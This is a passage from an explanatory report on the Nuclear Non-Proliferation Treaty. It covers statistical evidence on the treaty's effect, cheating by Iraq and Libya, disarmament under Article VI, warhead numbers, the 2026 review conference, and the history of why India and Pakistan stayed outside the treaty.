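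*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, explains why the treaty's effect is hard to measure. It distinguishes governments that never wanted a bomb from those that wanted one and gave it up reluctantly, under pressure or in the hope of getting technology. In other states, leaders joined and later leaders regretted it but found that leaving would attract too much attention. The treaty restrains the reluctant governments and perhaps the regretful ones, but the data count all of them simply as members. Weapons programmes are also secret, so scholars disagree about when some began and ended, and there are so few that reclassifying one or two can change a result. Of thirteen statistical studies that CSIS lists, six found less proliferation among members, and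 seven found mixed results or no significant link.

Kaplow (2015) argues that a treaty that merely sorts states in this way can still have effects, although some political scientists call such a treaty a screening device and assume that it changes nothing. Other governments can learn about a state's intentions from which non-proliferation agreements it joins, and this can affect what they do. On this view, a treaty that changed no member's plans could still help governments decide which countries to watch.

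### Fuhrmann and Lupu's test

*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful statistical attempt to separate the treaty's effect from the choice to join. According to CSIS, they first estimated how likely each country was to have ratified in each year, given its circumstances. They then paired country-years that looked very similar in the model, except that the country was a member in one and not in the other. This is the same comparison as the one within the strongly interested group in the example above, except that each state's leanings are estimated because they aren't known.

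They found that members were significantly less likely to seek the bomb or to acquire it. Among states at high risk of wanting a bomb, the estimated chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year was 6.65 per cent for non-members and 1.14 per cent for members. These figures don't show the treaty's effect on an average member such as Ireland or Fiji. If the yearly risks stayed constant, about half of the high-risk non-members would start a programme within ten years, compared with about 11 per cent of the high-risk members.

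Fuhrmann and Lupu's pairing can account for a country's wealth or its enemies, but not for a change of mind inside a government, which they cannot observe. South Africa, for example, joined after de Klerk had decided to give up the bombs, so membership did little to cause its later compliance. If many governments joined because they had already lost interest in weapons, the estimated effect is too large. There is also an error in the other direction, because the superpowers pressed hardest on the states they suspected of wanting weapons. South Korea was keener on a bomb than the average member, and cases like it would make the treaty look less effective than it is.

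According to CSIS, Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result, so the treaty probably had some effect. A more modest hidden factor could still make that effect much smaller than they estimated. CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that statistics can't settle the question because countries can't be randomly assigned to the treaty.

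### Members that cheated

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. Several members have tried to, however, and in some cases other governments did more than the treaty to stop them.

Iraq ratified the treaty in 1969. In 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, a reactor Iraq had bought from France, and Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Over the next ten years it tried several methods, including centrifuges, chemical processes and lasers, before settling on one that separates uranium with large magnets. Kroenig puts the cost at many billions of dollars. IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material and reported nothing wrong with it, while some of the secret work took place in undeclared buildings at the same site. After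 invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash effort to extract bomb material from reactor fuel that was under inspection. The Gulf War interrupted this in January 1991, and inspectors learned the extent of the programme only after Iraq's defeat.

Libya ratified the treaty in 1975 and was still seeking a bomb more than twenty years later. From 1997, the network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan supplied it with enrichment equipment and a weapon design. Libya never enriched a useful amount of uranium. It gave up the programme in December 2003 after secret talks with Britain and the United States, which had intelligence about its purchases.

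The treaty still made cheating harder. Iraq had to duplicate in secret, at great expense, work it could have done more simply in open plants, and Libya had to rely on smugglers. The IAEA's members also approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 because Iraq had hidden so much. But safeguards did not expose either programme, and they probably would not have stopped Iraq if it had not gone to war.

### Did civilian help spread the bomb?

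The treaty also obliges its parties to share nuclear technology, which could offset some of the effect of its prohibitions. Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries receiving peaceful help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially when they also faced a security threat. This is compatible with his later finding with Lupu, because membership may reduce a state's interest in the bomb while the help that comes with it increases that interest.

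Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow found a similar effect in the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which helps countries with peaceful uses of nuclear technology. Gartzke and Kroenig report that Brown and Kaplow concluded in 2014 that this help makes nuclear proliferation more likely. The result is awkward for the agency, which is supposed to both promote nuclear energy and prevent its misuse.

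Kroenig counted only "sensitive" assistance, meaning help with designing weapons, large amounts of bomb material, or help in building enrichment or reprocessing plants. He left out ordinary reactors, training and fuel. Twelve countries received sensitive help between 1958 and 1997, and it raised their risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 per cent, or about eightfold. Among the eighteen countries that had weapons programmes, it raised the risk by 338 per cent. To check whether other differences between countries explained the result, he also paired recipients with similar countries that had received no help, and the estimated increase rose to more than 1,200 per cent.

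These percentages rest on very few events. Nine countries acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 2000, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help. Kroenig removed each of the three in turn and got the same result, but each test still depends on the other two. His classification is also debatable in places. He says Egypt failed to get the bomb because it had no foreign supplier, but he also lists it as a recipient of French help with reprocessing in 1980. Counting Egypt as a recipient should, if anything, weaken his result, because it never got the bomb.

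A larger problem is that suppliers chose whom to help. In earlier work, Kroenig found that states tend to give sensitive assistance to countries with which they share an enemy. A shared enemy also gives the recipient a reason to want a bomb. China helped Pakistan, for example, after both had fought wars with India. Kroenig's analysis allows for rivalries, but a yes-or-no measure cannot capture how badly Pakistan wanted a weapon after India's test. The help probably sped up all three programmes, but it is much less certain how many would have failed without it.

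Five of Kroenig's twelve recipients of sensitive nuclear help (Taiwan, Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea) were already members of the treaty when the help began, so membership did not prevent such transfers. None of the five tested a bomb as a member in good standing, though North Korea tested one after announcing its withdrawal.

Other scholars dispute the link between civilian help and the bomb. Hymans (2011) argues that civil cooperation may often slow a developing country's progress towards nuclear weapons, for instance if scientists who train abroad do not come home. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* offers a different explanation. It argues that energy programmes might well lead to weapons if governments let them, but that they rarely do, partly because governments have worried about this since the beginning of the nuclear age and have intervened to prevent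 it.

Gibbons replies that studies such as Fuhrmann's and Kroenig's may help explain particular cases of proliferation but overlook what suppliers gained by offering nuclear help. The offer brought states into the treaty and gave them more to lose if they later decided to build a bomb. She may be right about the overall balance, although she does not measure it. Her argument fits ordinary reactors much better than reprocessing and enrichment plants. A supplier could have won a ratification by promising a power station without offering the means to make bomb material, and most of the danger Kroenig identified came from those means.

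### How much of the restraint came from the treaty?

The article *Durable institution under fire?* calls it remarkable that only nine states have nuclear weapons. South Africa gave up its bombs, and several other countries considered building them but did not.

The treaty does not explain every state's decision to go without nuclear weapons. Kennedy had feared fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. That year there were six, plus India, which had tested a device. Yet Japan, Switzerland, Egypt, Spain and Indonesia had not ratified the treaty, and West Germany, Italy and South Korea ratified it only that spring. Most of these states had already signed, which carried a lighter duty than ratifying, not to undermine the treaty, but for much of the period Kennedy worried about, something other than the treaty was holding them back. Sweden had largely abandoned its weapons plans before it joined.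 Argentina and Brazil set up a system for inspecting each other's nuclear plants in 1991, several years before either joined. American pressure stopped the weapons programmes of Taiwan and South Korea, and war stopped Iraq's.

Those cases suggest that the treaty has directly kept a handful of states from building a bomb, probably fewer than ten and perhaps fewer than five. No study has measured this number. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate would support a figure towards the upper end, but the selection problem is a reason to go lower.

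The treaty also made other forms of restraint work better. When the United States objected to Taiwan's secret nuclear work, it was asking a member to keep a promise, and inspectors could help check the result. The treaty also gave governments some evidence of what neighbours they distrusted were doing, which supports Kaplow's view that members reassured one another. In these cases, the treaty and American power would each have achieved less alone, so it makes little sense to divide the credit between them.

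*Durable institution under fire?* notes that the treaty achieved much of its success when two superpowers, and later the United States alone, dominated the world. If stronger rivals now make it harder for Washington to protect its allies and to pressure states seeking nuclear weapons, the treaty may provide less restraint than its past record suggests.

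## Have the nuclear powers kept their promise to disarm?

The world's nuclear arsenals shrank by more than four-fifths between 1986 and 2026. The United States and Russia made almost all of the cuts, and the end of the Cold War probably contributed more to them than the treaty did. Since 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states have also made more specific disarmament promises to the treaty's other members and have kept few of them. Whether they have broken Article VI depends on how much that article requires.

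### Two readings of Article VI

On a narrow reading, Article VI only requires governments to negotiate in good faith, so a government can comply even if the talks fail. The drafting history supports this reading, since the wording grew out of Mexico's "imperfect obligation". The article also covers general and complete disarmament, so defenders of this reading can argue that nuclear disarmament will have to wait until states give up other weapons too. American officials also cite their country's reductions since the Cold War as evidence that it is complying, according to the Belfer Center's *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress*.

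The broader reading comes from the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), an advisory opinion by the UN's main court. The General Assembly had asked whether international law ever permits a state to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. The judges found that this would generally be unlawful, but they could not decide about a state whose survival was at stake. They split seven to seven on that part, so the president cast the deciding vote. They agreed unanimously that states must "pursue in good faith and bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament in all its aspects. They called this an obligation to achieve a precise result, which goes further than a duty to try.

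*The International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion in the Nuclear Weapons Cases* explains that an advisory opinion binds nobody, unlike a judgment, which binds the states in the case. The General Assembly had not asked about disarmament, so the nuclear powers could treat the passage as an aside. The judges also set no deadline, which makes it hard to say when a state has failed. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had carried out 67 nuclear tests, tried to get a binding ruling against the nuclear-armed states. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction, and in 2016 the judges dismissed the cases against them without considering whether anybody had disarmed enough. No court has ruled on whether a nuclear power is complying with Article VI.

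Both readings require negotiations, but the nuclear-armed states are not currently holding any with each other, according to *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026). Daryl Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms reductions, and he concludes that none of the five can credibly claim to be complying. The United States could reply that it has proposed talks among all five and that China has refused. China answers that the countries with the largest arsenals should go first. On the narrow reading, each government can therefore blame another for the lack of negotiations, and bad faith is difficult to prove.

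### The promises of 1995, 2000 and 2010

Many non-nuclear-weapon states at first resisted extending the treaty indefinitely in 1995. They wanted assurances on disarmament before giving up the chance to withhold their agreement again at the end of a fixed period. According to BASIC (2026), a London research group, a package of measures resolved this. One decision extended the treaty indefinitely, another strengthened the review conferences, and a third set out principles and objectives for disarmament and non-proliferation. The members also adopted a resolution calling for a zone in the Middle East free of nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, which mattered most to Arab governments because Israel was outside the treaty.

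The treaty's extension was permanent and legally binding, while the disarmament objectives adopted with it were political commitments. The only objective with a clear date was a treaty banning all nuclear tests, due by the end of 1996. Negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on time, but it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. Eight of them, including the United States and China, never have, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Even so, none of the five has openly exploded a nuclear device since 1996, although the United States accuses China of a secret test in 2020. Another objective was a ban on producing uranium and plutonium for weapons, which governments have never seriously begun to negotiate.

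The 2000 conference went further and agreed thirteen "practical steps". The five nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals entirely, which made it harder to argue that elimination must wait for general disarmament. They also promised to rely less on nuclear weapons and to preserve a 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. The United States withdrew from that treaty two years later. The Bush administration would not reaffirm the thirteen steps at the 2005 conference, which ended without a substantive document.

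In 2010 the members agreed on a 64-point action plan, with 22 points on disarmament. The nuclear powers promised to speed up work on the thirteen steps and report back in 2014. The members also called for a 2012 conference on the Middle East zone, but it never took place. The mood was hopeful, since the United States and Russia had signed a new arms treaty a few weeks before. Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, recalls spontaneous applause in the General Assembly hall. No review conference since then has agreed on a substantive document.

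### Warhead numbers

The number of warheads grew for sixteen years after the treaty entered into force. It peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to about 12,200 by the beginning of 2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, 2025). The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated some of the cuts and made others separately in 1991, when one withdrew thousands of short-range weapons and the other did the same. Article VI may have made these cuts easier to justify, and the preambles of some of the arms treaties mention it. But both governments also had military and financial reasons to get rid of weapons they no longer needed.

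The total includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement. The military stockpile, meaning the warheads that armed forces could use, matters more for the current arms race. The following estimates, for January of each year, come from SIPRI (2026).

| State | Stockpile 2025 | Stockpile 2026 | Retired 2025 | Retired 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,477 | 1,342 |
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,150 | 1,020 |
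| Britain | 225 | 225 | – | – |
| France | 290 | 290 | – | 80 |
| China | 600 | 620 | – | – |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 490 | 510 | – | – |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,627 | 2,442 |

The total inventory fell by 54 warheads, from 12,241 to 12,187. The United States and Russia had 265 fewer retired warheads than a year earlier, which outweighed an increase of 131 in the world's stockpiles and the 80 retired French warheads counted for the first time. Russia accounts for 91 of the 131, but its stockpile may not really have grown. The institute revises its estimates every year as it learns more, and says that both the Russian and the American stockpiles seem to have been fairly stable in 2025.

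SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the world total of nuclear warheads will start rising in the coming years, because dismantling is slowing while deployment of new weapons is speeding up. If Russia and the United States kept dismantling retired warheads at the 2025 rate and retired no more, they would have none left in about nine years.

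China's arsenal is growing faster than any other. It has loaded hundreds of missiles into three new silo fields, and by about 2030 it could have as many intercontinental missiles as Russia or the United States. Even 1,000 Chinese warheads would be about a quarter of either country's stockpile. Britain raised the ceiling on its warhead numbers in 2021 and stopped publishing the size of its stockpile. In March 2026 President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal and said that France would no longer disclose its size.

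All five nuclear powers are also replacing or upgrading the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry their warheads. This need not increase the number of weapons, and a government can say it is only keeping its existing force safe and reliable. But a submarine entering service in the 2030s will probably serve for several decades, so building one suggests that a government does not expect to disarm in that time. Non-nuclear governments that complain about modernisation object to this as much as to the number of warheads.

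### The end of New START

The New START treaty, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, roughly those on long-range missiles and at bomber bases. It left out short-range weapons and warheads in storage, so it never capped either country's whole arsenal. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

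New START expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Russia offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but Washington has not taken up the offer and wants any future agreement to include China. The two largest arsenals now have no agreed limits for the first time since 1972. Both countries could increase their deployed forces fairly quickly by loading more warheads from storage onto each missile. SIPRI expects both to deploy more in the years ahead.

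New START's expiry does not by itself breach Article VI, which does not require any particular agreement. But the treaty was the strongest evidence that the nuclear powers were still carrying out the article, and Russia and the United States are now further from a successor than when they signed it.

### Why the conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed

Review conferences decide by consensus, so a single government can prevent agreement. In 2015 governments disagreed about the Middle East zone. Egypt and other Arab states wanted a fixed date for the conference that should have met in 2012, and the United States, backed by Britain and Canada, would not accept a plan that could go ahead without Israel's consent. In 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to accept references to the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its troops were occupying. On 26 August 2022 the members adopted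 only the procedural part of the report, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, notes that a single regional issue caused each deadlock, in 2015, 2022 and 2026, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. This would make it easier to agree on a document, but it would be difficult to apply to the Middle East zone, because the 1995 resolution was part of what Arab states got for agreeing to make the treaty permanent.

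### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. Its president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, told delegates that his goal was "to make everyone equally unhappy". He circulated a draft unusually early to leave more time for bargaining.

The first draft was 13 pages long and the last was eight. A United Nations comparison found the largest changes in the section on disarmament. The president had dropped or weakened criticism of growing arsenals, a call for a successor to New START and wording on the urgency of disarmament. He had also removed the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely did not entitle the nuclear powers to keep their weapons indefinitely. Many non-nuclear governments had understood the 1995 package that way.

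According to Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the nuclear powers were accusing one another of arms racing and secret testing but cooperated to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. They also weakened its provisions on regular reporting, which the treaty's members had first called for in 2000. Earlier drafts had required the five powers to present reports on their own conduct in open discussions during every review cycle. The final draft required this only for the next cycle and in a "private plenary", which Elbahtimy, a specialist at King's College London, thinks would probably have excluded campaigners and international organisations.

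The other governments had one clear success. Against American opposition, they kept a passage calling on the nuclear powers to ratify the test-ban treaty and continue their moratoriums on testing.

By the last day the main dispute was over a paragraph on compliance with IAEA inspection, which ended with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Iran had already promised as much in Article II. But the paragraph named no other country, and the word "never" went further than the treaty, which allows members to leave. Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the American delegation insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also objected that the president had dropped earlier wording condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites.

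The conference president could have put the draft to the delegates, which would have forced one of the two governments to object in public. He declined, saying he wanted to remain neutral, and announced that there was no consensus. The American delegate blamed Iran, suggested that the review conferences might have lost their relevance, and proposed saving the paragraphs on reforming the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported him, but Russia, China and Iran did not, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The next conference is due in 2031.

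The Iran sentence was the immediate cause of the failure, but an agreement would have done little for disarmament. The final text asked the nuclear powers only for "constructive dialogue" that could help future arms control discussions, whereas in 2000 they had undertaken to eliminate their arsenals. Elbahtimy reports that the diluted draft left many of the treaty's usual supporters indifferent to whether the conference adopted it. Chatham House thinks another dispute might have blocked the document if the Iran sentence had not. Russia was objecting to text on North Korea's weapons, for instance, and South Korea was unhappy that the conference's president had removed it.

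### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Well before 2026, some members had stopped relying on the review conferences and sought a comprehensive legal ban on nuclear weapons instead. The Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces this effort partly to the Court's 1996 finding that no such ban existed, although there were already bans on biological and chemical weapons. Austria, Mexico, Ireland and South Africa, among others, led the effort. They used the General Assembly, which can start negotiations by majority vote, so that the nuclear powers could not block them.

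In July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force on 22 January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms if it agrees to a timetable for destroying its weapons under international verification. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, this treaty applies the same prohibitions to all its members.

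The ban treaty had 75 parties and another 26 signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and neither have the countries that rely on American nuclear protection, because they would have to renounce it. The Arms Control Association reports that Japan did not send an observer to the members' meeting in March 2025, despite pressure at home after an organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors won the Nobel Peace Prize.

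No country with nuclear weapons has joined the ban treaty, so it places no legal duty on any of them. Its supporters hope that it will make the weapons less acceptable, as earlier bans did with other weapons, and that this will eventually affect governments outside it. They have little evidence of that so far. The nuclear powers warned that the ban would compete with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but no state has left the older treaty to join the new one. Members of the ban treaty describe the two as complementary, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

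### Does failure to disarm weaken non-proliferation?

Many diplomats share the UN disarmament chief's view that non-proliferation depends on disarmament. The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf calls this the linkage hypothesis. In *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012), he compares the arguments on both sides and concludes that signs of commitment to disarmament tend to increase support for non-proliferation, though he expects the effect to be modest.

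Knopf describes two ways the link could work. In a direct link, the nuclear powers' weapons lead another state to build its own. In an indirect link, states that don't want the bomb themselves become less willing to help stop others from getting it. His critics answer that governments build bombs because of regional rivals, so changes to the American or Russian arsenal make no difference to them. Knopf replies that the rival may itself be one of the treaty's five nuclear powers. Indian officials and commentators, for example, often cite China's bomb to explain India's.

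Some critics expect the reverse effect, that if the United States reduced its arsenal too far, allies under its protection might want weapons of their own. Knopf's research on security guarantees suggests that allies care less about the number of American warheads than about their relations with Washington and how closely it consults them. That may make further cuts less worrying, but it also means that a large arsenal will not reassure allies who have begun to doubt the United States. Germany and several other European governments have recently looked to France and Britain for additional nuclear protection, and France is increasing its arsenal.

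Knopf emphasizes the indirect link most, especially the role of fairness. Non-nuclear states are asked to accept new duties, such as the Additional Protocol's wider inspections, while the nuclear powers have not fulfilled their old ones. Psychological research shows that people who feel unfairly treated may refuse to cooperate even when refusing harms them. Knopf infers that some governments will not help enforce the treaty, even though the spread of nuclear weapons would harm them too.

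Knopf's critics point out that the large American and Russian cuts brought no noticeable increase in support for non-proliferation. Knopf answers that non-nuclear governments care less about warhead totals than about whether the nuclear powers mean to keep their weapons for good. He is probably right, since these governments complain about modernisation even when totals are falling. But intentions are harder to measure than warheads, which makes it harder to test whether disarmament builds support for non-proliferation. The 1990s brought deep cuts, many new treaty members and the Additional Protocol, but the end of the Cold War and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme could account for most of this without any link to disarmament.

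The behavior of discontented members gives little support to a direct link between slow disarmament and proliferation. No state has left the treaty because the nuclear powers failed to disarm, and North Korea gave other reasons for withdrawing. Scheinman (2021) notes that the number of nuclear-armed states is the same as thirty years earlier. The governments that complain most about Article VI have usually responded by calling for more disarmament, and many have accepted a further ban on nuclear weapons themselves. Iran's UN mission claimed after the 2026 conference that the treaty has no future without disarmament, but Iran was defending its own record on inspections at the time.

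The evidence for the indirect link is somewhat better. Brazil's 2008 defence strategy ruled out any tightening of the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament, and Brazil still has no Additional Protocol. It also has other reasons to limit inspections, such as protecting its centrifuge design. Egypt has refused the protocol too, mainly because of Israel. Brazil and Egypt belong to the New Agenda Coalition, six governments that have pressed the nuclear powers to disarm since 1998. The other four (Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa) have all accepted the protocol. Two refusals among six is not far from the proportion of all treaty members with no protocol in force, which is about a quarter.

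States can also withhold cooperation in ways that are harder to see than refusing to sign an agreement. At the end of the 2026 conference, the United States wanted its document to include a statement against Iran that many other members broadly agreed with. But after the nuclear powers had removed most of the disarmament commitments, few of those members had much reason to fight for the document.

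## Why did India, Pakistan and Israel never join?

India's main public objection to the treaty is that it is unfair to states without nuclear weapons. For many years, Pakistan said it would not join because India would not. Israel has mostly avoided the subject. Historians who have worked through the archives think each government was mainly worried about a particular enemy. India and Israel also had more to give up than most countries, because both could already build a bomb or nearly could.

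The General Assembly's vote in June 1968 was a poor guide to which states would stay outside the treaty. Pakistan and Israel voted to commend it and India abstained, according to the UN General Assembly's record of the vote, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1968). Twenty other states abstained, and Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against. All twenty-four of those states have since joined. Commending the text did not oblige a state to sign it, so Pakistan and Israel could please the superpowers while giving up little.

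### India's search for protection from China

China tested its first atomic bomb in October 1964, two years after its army had defeated India's in a border war in the Himalayas. India already had a research reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, which could have been the start of a bomb programme. Its government had always opposed nuclear weapons and still did, but it would not rule them out for good. In March 1967 the foreign minister, M. C. Chagla, told parliament that India could make a bomb and had decided not to, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *A-Bomb Capability Claimed By India* (1967). He added that India's security would be "of paramount importance" in any decision about a treaty.

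*Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar, 2022), a history of the Indian programme based on archives in several countries, argues that its leaders wanted freedom of action above all. They bought reactors and other equipment from many suppliers and deliberately left it unclear which of it might have military uses. Accepting limits was also unpopular. In January 1967, Indians learned that the head of the atomic energy programme, Vikram Sarabhai, had agreed to IAEA inspection of a single Canadian-designed reactor. Newspapers attacked him, and a Communist leader demanded his resignation.

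India could have avoided building a bomb if others had promised to deter China. In April 1967 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to Moscow, Washington, London and Paris with Sarabhai. Because India wanted to stay out of both Cold War blocs, Jha asked both superpowers for the promise. *Nuclear Security* (Jha 1967), his secret report on the trip, lists the terms he gave the State Department. The promise had to cover threats as well as attacks and apply whatever the merits of the dispute, and the guarantors had to act at once and consult the Security Council afterwards.

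He did not get these terms. American officials wanted to avoid any promise that would need new Senate approval. The Soviet government rejected Jha's draft without giving specific objections, and its own revised draft referred to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not agreed to sign. According to Sarkar, national security adviser Walt Rostow recommended that Johnson do nothing about the Soviet text because it would have ruled out American first use of nuclear weapons in conflicts such as those in Korea and Vietnam.

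Jha thought a general guarantee was bound to be weak, because the more countries it covered, the vaguer it would have to be. He also doubted that the wording mattered much. He expected both superpowers, as rivals of China, to take strong action if China attacked India in the near future, with or without a guarantee, and he thought a government that did not want to act could find an excuse to evade even a formal treaty. In a further note on 3 May, which Sarkar quotes, he advised against giving up the right to make nuclear weapons "in perpetuity", whatever guarantee India received.

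Gandhi had probably reached the same view already. On 19 April, the day Jha and Sarabhai met Johnson, she wrote to President de Gaulle that China's military strength was too great a danger for India to give up developing nuclear weapons. De Gaulle replied that he understood. In June 1967 China tested a hydrogen bomb, only thirty-two months after its first atomic test. That autumn Chinese and Indian troops fought at two mountain passes in Sikkim, a small kingdom under Indian protection.

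### What India said in public and in private

At the Geneva disarmament talks, India argued that the draft treaty discriminated between states. M. A. Husain, who had been making this case as the country's representative there, listed India's four public objections in a secret note to the government, *NPT and Security Assurances* (1968). These were that the treaty did not stop the nuclear powers from building more weapons (which Indian diplomats called vertical proliferation), had no effective link to disarmament, would hamper peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and imposed inspection only on the states without weapons.

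India also wanted the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. Husain called the American offer to supply such explosions to other countries "atomic apartheid", according to *NPT@50*, A. Vinod Kumar's study of the Indian files for IDSA, a defence research institute in New Delhi.

In private, Husain was much less sure of the Indian case. He wrote that the demand to stop vertical proliferation was "purely tactical" and not very convincing, because most governments understood the treaty to be about the spread of weapons to new countries. He called the distinction between peaceful and military explosions "scientifically untenable". He also advised his government not to emphasize China too much. If China appeared to be the main reason for refusing, the nuclear powers could offer India better assurances and then expect it to sign. Talk of the Chinese threat would also encourage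 the Indians who wanted a bomb.

A committee of senior officials then decided that India should vote for proposals to strengthen the draft's wording on disarmament, but explain that they did not go far enough. The prime minister's secretary, P. N. Haksar, put this into the instructions for India's delegate in New York, adding in brackets that it was "safe to predict that they will not" go far enough (Haksar, 1968, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*). He also told the delegate not to mention Pakistan.

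Kumar concludes that India used the language of principle to cover its national interest. The notes are very good evidence that the government had made up its mind before the final debate and would have refused an improved text. They are weaker evidence that it did not believe what it said, because Haksar also argued from principle in a document he never expected foreigners to read. He wrote that signing would create a false impression of progress on disarmament and that staying out would be a form of protest. He pointed out that India had refused to sign the peace treaty with Japan after the Second World War because that was unequal too. The government may have sincerely held the principle and also found it convenient.

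Kumar also infers from Husain's advice that by 1968 India did not really want a guarantee. Gandhi gave a similar impression that April, when the Canadian high commissioner tried to persuade her to sign. She told him that promises were too often broken and that she had sent Jha abroad only to find out what her predecessor had discussed, according to the U.S. Embassy in New Delhi's cable *NPT Canadians Continue Efforts to Enlist Indian Adherence* (1968). The embassy heard this secondhand, and it does not fit Jha's report, since he had negotiated over detailed drafts. More likely, the government wanted a guarantee in 1967, failed to get a good one, and then preferred to say it had never asked.

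### From refusal to the tests of 1998

Historians disagree about whether India was already choosing the bomb when it refused to sign. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power*, an article on American policy towards India in the 1960s, calls the refusal a tacit decision in favour of the bomb. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* relies on a 1968 note in which Haksar urged a nuclear stand-off with China "as soon as possible". However, Joshi finds in *Waiting for the Bomb* that foreign ministry leaders rejected similar notes and that the government did not support a crash weapons programme.

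According to the American cable, an Indian diplomat who had just looked into his country's atomic energy programmes told the Canadians in confidence that he could find nothing India could quickly turn to weapons work. Nobody had updated a three-year-old estimate of what a bomb would cost. Together with Joshi's finding, this suggests that in 1968 India was protecting its right to build a bomb later and had not yet begun to build one.

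On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called it a peaceful explosion. The Wilson Center's *Newly Declassified Docs on India's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1973-1976* (2015) describes a long dispute over the motive. Some scholars see the test as a step in a plan dating from the 1940s, and others think Indira Gandhi was responding to the domestic politics and foreign policy of the time. India's later conduct fits the second view better. Sarkar (2012) notes in *India's nuclear limbo as a normative challenge to the nuclear non-proliferation regime* that India made no immediate effort to turn the device into a weapon. It asked in international meetings why only the superpowers should be allowed peaceful explosions.

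Although India feared China, it waited until the late 1980s to build an arsenal. Andrew Kennedy's *India's Nuclear Odyssey* attributes the delay to implicit support from the superpowers against China, much as Jha had predicted. Soviet support faded in the late 1980s, and Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's proposals for disarmament failed. India then built weapons without announcing them. *Nuclear Weapons*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of George Perkovich's history of the Indian bomb, gives more weight to domestic restraints. Indian leaders liked to think of their country as morally superior to the nuclear powers, they were reluctant to let the army into the programme, and money was short.

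The two explanations are compatible, because leaders who felt fairly safe could give weight to moral standing. By the 1990s they felt less safe. In 1995 the treaty's members also made it permanent, which fixed India's place in the lower class. In May 1998 a new government led by the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party tested five nuclear devices. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee announced the first three tests on 11 May and wrote to President Clinton that China was a nuclear power on India's border and had helped Pakistan become one.

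### Pakistan

Pakistan voted for the treaty, but its original position was that it would not sign unless India did, and India clearly would not. A week after the General Assembly's vote, both countries abstained on the nuclear powers' offer of help to non-nuclear members (UN Security Council, 1968). Pakistan's condition was probably sincere, because it had no weapons programme to protect at that time, was much weaker than India, and would have gained a lot if both had joined.

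Pakistan decided to seek a nuclear bomb after losing the war of December 1971. India's army helped East Pakistan break away to become Bangladesh and captured around 90,000 prisoners. Pakistan had been an American ally since the 1950s and was friendly with China, but neither country intervened to save it. In January 1972 the new president, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gathered the country's leading scientists and asked them to build a bomb. This was more than two years before India's test, which made the project more urgent and easier to justify.

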